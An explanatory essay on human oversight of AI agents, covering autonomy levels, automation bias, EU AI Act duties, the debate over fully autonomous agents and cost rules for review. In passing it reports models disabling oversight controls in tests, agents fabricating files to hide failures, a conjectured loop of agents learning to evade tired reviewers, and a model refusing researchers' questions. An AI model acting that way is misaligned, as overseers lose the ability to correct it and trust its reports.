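# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems: when to keep people in a decision, and how to make it legible and reversible

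## What it means to keep a person in an AI decision

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions. The designer decides which of the system's choices a person must see, approve or be able to stop, and what information that person is shown. Engineers faced these questions decades ago in chemical plants and on flight decks. The questions have returned with AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing records. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent with access to a database may have changed the data before anyone reads about it.

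A company might ask an agent to delete the records of its inactive customers. The agent has to turn "inactive" into a rule, such as no login for two years, and then delete every record that matches. That rule would also match customers who never log in but pay by standing order every month or have an open warranty claim. The company could lose records it needs even though nobody acted maliciously and the agent made no technical mistake.

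### In the loop, on the loop, or in name only

A person is in the loop when the system's decision cannot take effect until that person acts, usually by approving it. The usual method is an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. In the customer-records case, the deletion does not run until a data manager clicks "allow".

A person is on the loop when the system acts on its own while the person watches and can intervene. Here the deletion starts at once, and the manager follows a progress log with a stop button beside it. The button is less useful the faster the deletion runs. If the database erases 12,400 records in four seconds, she has no real chance to stop it.

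Some people are formally responsible for an AI agent's actions but cannot control them. Suppose company policy makes a head of customer data accountable for all deletions, but she receives no prompts and cannot stop the agent, or she receives prompts faster than anyone could read them. If the agent deletes the wrong records, she takes the blame, but making her accountable did nothing to prevent the mistake.

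Companies use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found technology firms applying the phrase to AI that assists a person, to agents that hand over at key moments, and to people who review finished work. For example, Operator, an OpenAI agent for online tasks, handed control to the user for login credentials and payment details. Review of finished work puts a person in the loop only if the work has no effect until the reviewer approves it. A draft report can wait for approval, but a deletion has usually happened by the time anyone reviews it. The article also raises the more basic doubt that people may not be the better deciders, which is a question for experiments rather than definitions.

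### Legibility and reversibility

Legibility is the degree to which a person can correctly judge, in the time available, what a system will do or has done, and why. It is a much higher standard than disclosure, which requires only that someone give the person the information.

Suppose the approval prompt for the customer records discloses everything by showing the full database query and the number of rows it matches. A manager who can't read the query learns almost nothing from it, and one who can may still forget that telephone customers never log in. A different prompt might show that the rule matches 12,400 accounts, 310 of which made a payment in the last ninety days, and display five of those 310. The manager is far more likely to spot the problem with this second prompt, even though it contains less information.

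People can also misjudge their own part in the work. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Even when an agent reports every step accurately, its user may not realize that it is waiting for her to act.

Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the state before an action, with how much effort or loss, and for how long. If the company hides the records for thirty days before erasing them, someone can undo a mistake in a few clicks during that time. If it relies on last night's backup, a full restore wipes out today's orders. If the agent also emailed 12,400 people to tell them their accounts were closed, a backup can't unsend the emails. The company can then only take a compensating action, a later action that offsets an effect nobody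 can undo, such as a refund for a wrong charge or, here, an apology.

Legibility and reversibility depend on each other. A thirty-day window for reversing a decision helps only if somebody notices the error in that time. But the window also gives more people a chance to notice it. A customer who cannot log in will complain, for example, and that complaint is a check the company did not have to design.

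### Five levels of autonomy

An autonomy level states how far a system's designers let it act without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. To isolate that role, the paper's example keeps the agent, model, tools and request the same at every level and changes only the user's part. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The table applies the five levels to the customer records.

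| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The manager writes the rule and runs the deletion; the agent suggests a search when she wants one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time | She handles the doubtful accounts and leaves the clear ones to the agent |
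| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, can pause the agent, may have no way to take over | The agent proposes a rule, asks her what "inactive" should cover, and revises it |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials, resolves blockers, signs off consequential actions | The agent settles the rule and asks her to confirm the deletion |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off | The agent deletes the records; she can read that it did |

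The difference between level 3 and level 4 can be nearly invisible on screen, because at both levels the agent draws up a plan and shows it to the user. At level 3 the agent asks for comments and revises the plan in response, while at level 4 it shows the plan for transparency and carries on. A level 3 agent might also ask what the user needs from a report, where a level 4 agent would pick a format and ask the user to confirm it. With the customer records, asking "What counts as inactive?" gives the manager a chance to mention standing orders. If the agent asks "Delete 12,400 inactive accounts?" instead, it has already decided what counts as inactive, and the manager can't tell from the question whether accounts with standing orders are included.

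Level 4 puts a person in the loop only for actions that need sign-off. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, and about how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. An agent that classes a deletion as routine maintenance will not ask for approval. They suggest letting the user specify in advance which actions require approval, which helps with the cases the user anticipates. They also point out that if a level 4 agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are close to those of a level 5 agent that earns it without approval. At level 5 the person is still on the loop, but the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

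A low level of autonomy is not right in every setting. Feng and colleagues say full autonomy may suit a closed test environment, or material so complex that the user's interventions would add errors.

Their central claim is that developers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability, meaning what it is able to do. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, working through large volumes of sums in the background. They call the range of tools an agent has its agency, and treat it as another thing developers can adjust. So the company could withhold permission to delete and let the agent only flag accounts, or grant the permission and require approval for its use.

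The claim that designers choose an agent's autonomy is partly true by definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers have built an agent to operate without its user. Lassiter and Bent use the word for an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which designers cannot simply choose. Under either definition, a company with a more capable model can still keep the approval step, and removing it is a decision someone makes.

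Design choices are harder to separate from an agent's ability when measuring its autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no user, then with increasing help until it passes a set score, and assigning its level based on the help it needed. A low result could mean that the designers made the agent ask for help, or that it was not good enough to manage alone. Their essay outlines this procedure without running it, and supports the five levels with argument and worked scenarios. The levels describe the roles available to a person. Whether a person can still perform a role after the agent has taken over most of the work is a separate and much older problem.

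### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the human operator's role in automated systems, mainly process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

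Automation takes away the easy parts of the operator's job and, ironically, makes the hard parts harder. The operator meets the hard cases with less and less practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades along with manual skill when it isn't used often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran processes by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

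Having a person monitor the system is not a reliable safeguard either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have no clear standard for judging a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do, so Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task".

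Bainbridge's evidence comes from plant operators and laboratory studies, and not all of it transfers. A reactor can fail in seconds, while a manager approving a deletion may have hours. An approval prompt also demands a response, which a quiet dial does not, though the logbook example suggests that a forced response can mean little. Her point about skill transfers better. Suppose a clerk used to clear out inactive accounts by hand each quarter and knew that telephone customers never log in. Two years after an agent takes over the task, the clerk leaves, and her successor approves deletions without having learned this about telephone customers. Bainbridge foresaw the same problem in plants, where former manual operators were monitoring the new systems using skills that the next generation would not have.

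She still saw a place for automation, and recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Operators should practise, on a simulator or by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift, and automatic systems should fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to keep them legible by using methods and criteria, and working at a rate, that the person can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically".

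A reviewer may let an error through because they have lost the skill to spot it. Even a fully competent reviewer may do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many approval prompts, can make this worse. The measure that matters for all of these problems is the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful actions that a reviewer stops. It also applies to an automatic reviewer, a separate model or rule set that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

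### What EU law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

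Much of this corresponds loosely to legibility and reversibility. A person can be aware of automation bias and still rely too much on the system. Someone with the power to reverse an output can't restore what the agent deleted if the company keeps no copy. Defining a "safe state" also takes thought, because an agent that stops halfway through the customer table may leave orders that aren't linked to any customer. The Article's wording is general, and all these measures scale with the system's risk, autonomy and context, so the provider has a good deal left to decide.

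Deployers, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. On paper, at least, requiring "authority" rules out an overseer who has responsibility but no power. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a legal note for employers, the Commission's draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk similarly focuses on a system's actual influence on employment decisions, and having a human formally make the final decision will not necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk class.

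These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The start was delayed partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

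The customer-records agent would probably stay outside these rules even then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, insurance, education and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, and routine cleanup of a sales database resembles none of them. The company would have to decide for itself how much oversight the deletion needs.

### Two ways to get it wrong

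A company might remove the person too early. Suppose an agent deletes inactive accounts thirty times without a complaint, so the company switches off the approval step. The company then buys a competitor and imports its customers, but the import leaves the login date blank for 3,000 active accounts. The agent treats a blank as no login and deletes them. The first complaint arrives twenty days later, after the fourteen-day backups have expired. A manager who saw the number of deletions jump might have asked why. The thirty earlier runs were evidence that the agent worked when login dates were filled in, but they hadn't tested it on missing dates.

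The company might instead keep a person who checks nothing. The approval step stays on, and the manager gets sixty prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. The prompt for the 3,000 accounts looks like the others, and she allows it in two seconds. Usage data would be needed to show how often people behave like this. The company loses the same records as before, and has also used her time and delayed the work. Worse, it may have skipped the longer backup because somebody was approving every deletion. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

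The obvious fix for either error tends to cause the other. After the unattended deletion, the company adds prompts until nobody reads them, then removes them when it notices. The company could instead ask the manager once, before the agent searches, what "inactive" means. It could then show her the matching accounts that have paid recently or have no login date, and keep the deleted records recoverable until the next billing cycle has passed.

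## The argument against making autonomy the goal, and the replies

A company could save its data manager time by letting its customer-records agent delete accounts without asking anyone. Several groups of researchers argue that developers should not aim for that kind of independence, even where they can achieve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people rises as they cede more control to an agent, and conclude that nobody should build a fully autonomous one.

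The argument has four steps. As an agent becomes more autonomous, it takes over decisions that people used to make. Handing over those decisions adds risk. A fully autonomous agent can also get around the limits people set for it. Finally, full autonomy offers no clear benefit to justify the risk.

### Does risk rise with the control people give up?

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much the AI model controls the way a program runs. The table applies their five levels to the customer records.

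| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | The customer-records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | The model summarises the account list and the program prints the summary |
| Router | Which of the program's fixed paths to take | What happens on each path | The model sends each account down a "keep" path or a "review" path |
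| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools do | The model picks the search tool and sets the cut-off at two years |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | The model searches, checks payments and deletes until it judges the job done |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | The model writes its own deletion program and runs it |

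On this scale, more autonomy means less human control by definition. It measures something different from the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role. An agent that writes its own deletion program but waits for the manager's approval before running it would be at the top of this scale and one level below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues narrow what they argue against by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a test environment may not qualify.

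To show that risk rises along the scale, they collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and grouped them under fourteen values. For nine of these, including safety, security and privacy, they judge that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five, such as efficiency and assistance to the user, they find that more autonomy can increase both benefit and risk. They measured no harm at any level, so these are reasoned judgments about the literature. Their argument about security is the most convincing because they explain how the risk arises. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach its developers didn't foresee.

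Risk also depends on more than autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with its efficacy (roughly, its power to affect the world), the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. The calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe can do little harm even though it runs unattended, while an agent that can transfer money could do a lot of harm even if its user approves each payment. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is more plausible for a single agent whose tools and tasks stay the same. If a company removes a reviewer who was stopping some of the agent's bad actions, those actions go through. Even then, the claim fails if the reviewer's own mistakes cause more harm than she prevents.

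Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The human check worked, but it depended on a second source of information, which a manager who sees only the agent's own summary doesn't have.

The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the weakest of the four. The paper itself says that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. The claim therefore depends on showing that an agent that sometimes asks for guidance can provide nearly all of that help, but the paper asserts this without a comparison. It does respond to people who want full autonomy, some of whom say it could offset human error, or that a fully autonomous general AI could help with climate change and hunger. It replies that even a general AI should leave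 people some control, which restates its position and doesn't address the point about human error.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach the same conclusion from a different definition. They borrow three levels from earlier work on control systems: a system pursues objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. The customer-records agent could write all its own code without being fully autonomous in this sense, as long as it kept to the job of removing inactive accounts.

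The strongest of their twelve arguments is that an AI system might sidestep human control. People can correct a biased system once they notice the bias, but a system that disables its own oversight removes the means of correcting it. As evidence, they cite tests by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls when the testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The tests show that models can do this under pressure, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

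Some of the other arguments are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues cite a count of AI incidents in the media that stayed below 100 for seven years and passed 600 after February 2023. That was a few months after ChatGPT launched, so the rise could reflect wider use and more press coverage, and it is weak evidence about autonomy. They also note that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced its answer. They treat this as a reason for oversight, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an overseer who reads the reasoning will spot the problem.

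### High automation and high control at once

All of this assumes that people lose control as machines gain autonomy. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces the assumption to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts while ignoring the person. Shneiderman replaces it with two axes, one for how much the machine does and one for how much control the person has, so a designer can aim for a lot of both.

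A phone camera sets the focus and corrects for a shaking hand, but its user sees a preview, chooses when to take the picture and can tap the screen to focus on something else. Shneiderman compares four designs for a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief. A simple drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. A machine could vary the dose using body sensors, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger would let the patient decide, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors to suit the dose to the patient, explains the limits, and has a hospital control centre monitoring hundreds of pumps.

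These examples show that high automation and high control can go together under favourable conditions. The camera's user knows what picture she wants, sees it in advance and can take another. A manager can preview a deletion only if someone has built that feature. Shneiderman says that combining high automation and high control for complex, poorly understood tasks is still at the research frontier. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, which his framework lacks. Until somebody develops them, a company can claim that any product scores high on both.

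He doesn't recommend maximum human control everywhere. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it. On some aircraft, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground, because a mistake in the air could be fatal. He puts the automatic flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor, at the other extreme. The manual didn't mention the system, and the pilots had no training in how to override it.

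Speed does not always end human control, either, because people may still be able to reverse an action they were too slow to stop. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which applies the two axes to human oversight, gives high-speed trading as a case where people cannot react in time and their authority becomes meaningless. Shneiderman is less pessimistic about the same example, noting that with good logs, market managers can often repair the damage from a crash that took minutes.

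If Shneiderman is right, the objection to autonomy applies only to highly automated systems that leave people little control, so it gives no reason to avoid automation that people can still direct. But he concedes that two of the problems Bainbridge described, fading skills and failing vigilance, remain unsolved.

### What supervising agents does to the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centres on those two problems. Two of the three also worked on the 2025 paper, which recommended keeping people in partial control. The new paper casts doubt on whether people who keep that control stay able to use it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

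Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and say that long use of agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. They add recent studies of AI users to the older research. In one, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The evidence for this step is uneven in quality. Some of it is developers' own accounts of how dull the work is. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which its authors call initial evidence. But the essay writers were not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is not a direct measure of how many errors people miss.

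The paper then describes a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they finish and how often users object. When a tired manager approves a deletion after two seconds, the record shows only that she approved it. A developer who treats this as a success rewards the agent for whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. The next version is easier to approve, and she checks even less.

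There is evidence for parts of the loop. The authors cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. The loop as a whole is conjecture, and the authors say only that it can happen. It requires enough approvals from tired reviewers to enter the training data to change the model, and developers to miss the change. A developer could test it by training one model on the approvals of rested reviewers and another on those of tired ones, then comparing how many errors fresh reviewers miss in each model's output. The authors also suggest that an agent might learn what its overseer never inspects and hide problems there, which is even more speculative. Researchers have caught agents concealing failures, for instance by fabricating files, but an agent can do that without knowing a reviewer's habits.

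Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the tools does make search engines a poor guide to what will happen with agents, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

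Others expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Critics of autonomy as a goal partly agree, but point out that a tired reviewer still has to read both, and that an explanation can increase her trust in a wrong answer. They want developers to design for the reviewer's limited attention and employers to protect it, for example by giving reviewers breaks.

### The case for taking the person out

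Human review takes time and money. Two minutes on each of the manager's sixty daily prompts adds up to two hours, and the agent may have to wait for every answer. Some supporters of full autonomy also say that people are a bottleneck on society's progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people makes them redundant and leaves them with a sense of lost value. That may be a good reason to protect jobs, but it doesn't show that the checking is worth the delay. A more practical answer is to review less, as when the manager approves the rule for "inactive" once instead of approving every deletion.

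A human reviewer may also have worse judgment than the system, and can do harm by overruling it as well as by trusting it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gathers evidence from courts and police forces. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

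This is a serious objection to the idea that a person always makes a decision safer, but it has limits. A judge may have legitimate reasons to detain someone that the algorithm doesn't account for, so not every override is a mistake. Green also cites high error rates and bias in the algorithms. His evidence concerns tools that produce a score or a match, while an agent takes many steps, any of which could go wrong.

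Supporters of autonomy can also argue that oversight will become unnecessary as alignment improves and AI more reliably does what people want. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake per 1,000 actions, and its reviewer catches half of these mistakes but also blocks 1% of harmless actions. Over 2,000 actions, she would stop one harmful action and about twenty harmless ones. If the agent is sorting routine emails, the company might do better without her. If it is deleting records that have no backup, catching that one mistake could be worth the twenty delays.

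Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that the strong version of this argument relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on human preferences is an unreliable way to align a system when people prefer confident and agreeable answers. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because different users want conflicting things. These are good reasons to keep oversight now, but they don't refute the claim that a much more reliable system would need less of it.

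Adewumi and colleagues refuse to put a time limit on their position because, they say, some of their arguments will always hold. But the misbehaviour of models in 2024 and 2025 can't by itself justify a permanent ban. Supporters of autonomy face the harder problem of knowing when a system has become reliable enough. A mistake rate of one in 1,000 only helps if someone has measured it under the conditions the agent will face, and the records agent's thirty clean runs did not include blank login dates.

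### When a human check excuses a bad system

Green also objects that oversight rules give officials and the public false reassurance, so agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found that they rely on forms of oversight that people mostly cannot perform.

In a 2016 case, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness apply, and discretion is a poor remedy because judges often don't notice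 how much a score has influenced them.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators. Green accepts that they could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the technology's vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

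This objection counts against a company that adds a weak approval step and then calls its agent safe. It also weakens the 2025 case for semi-autonomous agents, which depends on the remaining human control being real. But it doesn't support removing the person and running the same system alone. Green rejects that, and he also rejects a ban on all government algorithms. He wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human check in writing, with evidence that the check works, and to win public approval before using them. Under this approach, the records company would ask whether the agent should be able to delete anything before asking who should approve deletions.

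### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Weapons are hard to place in any of these schemes. Shneiderman lists defensive weapons among the systems that must act too fast for human control. But he also blames excessive autonomy for a disaster in the Iraq War, when a Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2026 the question of who sets the limit on autonomy became a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

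On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Amodei argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. But he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He had also offered to help make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His objection to fully autonomous weapons therefore depends on the current state of the technology, unlike the position of Adewumi and colleagues.

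A few hours earlier, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on social media that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams, which quotes the post. But the department wanted Anthropic to accept use of its models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). So both sides said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic could insist on it. Parnell's phrase was also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who watches a screen while the weapon fires.

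On 3 March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from defence contracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says Anthropic later resolved.

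The rulings concerned procurement law and free speech, and did not settle whether an AI system can choose targets safely. They do expose a gap in the argument for human control, because it is unclear which people should have that control. Anthropic wanted limits that would keep a person in the decision to fire. The department saw a supplier's limits as a threat to its commanders' control, because a model able to refuse bad orders could also refuse good ones.

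Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

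## Theory: when asking a person is worth the cost

The dispute over autonomy is partly about costs. A reviewer's time costs money, and so do the mistakes she misses and the correct actions she blocks. Decision theory compares these options by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A company has to estimate the probabilities separately, but the calculation shows which ones matter and how far off an estimate can be before the decision changes.

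### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted her calendar. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

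Suppose she loses ten seconds when the program opens a calendar she doesn't want, and twenty when she wants the calendar and has to open it by hand. Answering a question takes her four seconds either way. If there is a 10% chance that she wants the calendar, she loses two seconds on average if the program does nothing, four if it asks and nine if it acts. At 80%, she loses sixteen seconds on average if it does nothing and only two if it acts. The program should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 60%, and act above 60%.

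These thresholds depend on how much time a wrong action or a question would take from the user. If a wrong action wasted 1,000 seconds, the program should keep asking until it was 99.6% sure. If a question took more than about seven seconds, it should never ask. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry. He also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the whole week, so that a wrong guess would do less harm.

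Horvitz assumes in his calculation that the user's answer is correct. That is reasonable for a calendar entry, since the user knows whether she wants it. But a manager asked to approve the deletion of 12,400 accounts may give the wrong answer, so a rule for approval prompts has to account for that chance of error.

### A rule for reviewing an action

The rule needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
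- c is the catch rate.
- L is the loss if a wrong action goes through.
- R is the cost of one review.
- f is the chance that the reviewer stops a correct action.
- D is the cost of stopping a correct action.

Without review, the company expects to lose p·L on each action. With review, it still loses p·(1−c)·L from the errors she misses. It also pays R for her time and expects to lose (1−p)·f·D from correct actions she stops. Review is cheaper when

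p·L > p·(1−c)·L + R + (1−p)·f·D.

Taking p·(1−c)·L from both sides gives the rule. The agent should ask when

**p·c·L > R + (1−p)·f·D.**

Suppose 1% of the agent's proposed deletions are wrong, and each wrong one costs $10,000. The manager catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $5 of her time. She also stops 2% of correct deletions, at a cost of $50 each. Each review then prevents an average loss of $80 (0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000) and costs an average of $5.99, including the cost of stopping correct deletions. The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and experiments have often found much lower rates, but here review would be worth its cost even if she caught only 6% of the errors. At the 80% rate, it would be worth its cost unless fewer than about one in 1,300 proposed deletions were wrong.

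Engineers have long used similar comparisons. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* compares how often a person and a machine miss faults or raise false alarms, to decide which of them should detect faults. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule much like the review rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting a reading with the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain. Under this rule, a single confidence threshold won't suit every field on a form, because a wrong payment amount can cost far more than a wrong postcode.

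Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such a rule on records from the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A model used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would be too warm each day. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at three times. If the reviewer is always right, they should check a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. When the cost of a missed warm day was lowered to five times that of a review, the review policy cost slightly more than having no reviewer.

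Yu and colleagues also worked out how accurate the reviewer has to be. If her decision replaces the model's, overall accuracy improves only when she is right more often than the model on the cases she sees. In their test, she had to be right more than about 93% of the time. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The researchers simulated these reviewers and made them equally likely to err on easy and hard cases. Real reviewers probably err more often on hard cases, which are the ones a company most wants them to check.

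### What an undo changes

Suppose the company starts keeping deleted records for a while. Somebody notices 95% of wrong deletions in time to restore the records, which costs $50 per error. The other 5% still cost $10,000 each. The average loss per error falls to 0.95 × $50 + 0.05 × $10,000, or $547.50. Review now prevents an average loss of $4.38 per deletion and still costs $5.99, so it is no longer worth the cost.

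| Situation | Average loss per error | Review gains | Review costs | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undo | $10,000 | $80.00 | $5.99 | Yes |
| No undo, reviewer catches only 5% of errors | $10,000 | $5.00 | $5.99 | No |
| No undo, one error in 2,000 actions | $10,000 | $4.00 | $6.00 | No |
| Undo, 95% of errors noticed in time | $547.50 | $4.38 | $5.99 | No |
| Undo, 90% of errors noticed in time | $1,045 | $8.36 | $5.99 | Yes |

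With the undo in place, a reviewer who caught more errors would hardly help. Even if she caught every error, she would prevent a loss of only $5.48, which covers the cost of her time but not the cost of the correct deletions she stops.

The conclusion depends heavily on the share of errors that people notice in time. If it is below about 93%, review is worthwhile again. The company has to measure this share with the approval step switched off, because the manager may have been the one noticing the errors. For the accounts with blank login dates, the first complaint came after the backups had expired, so the undo was useless.

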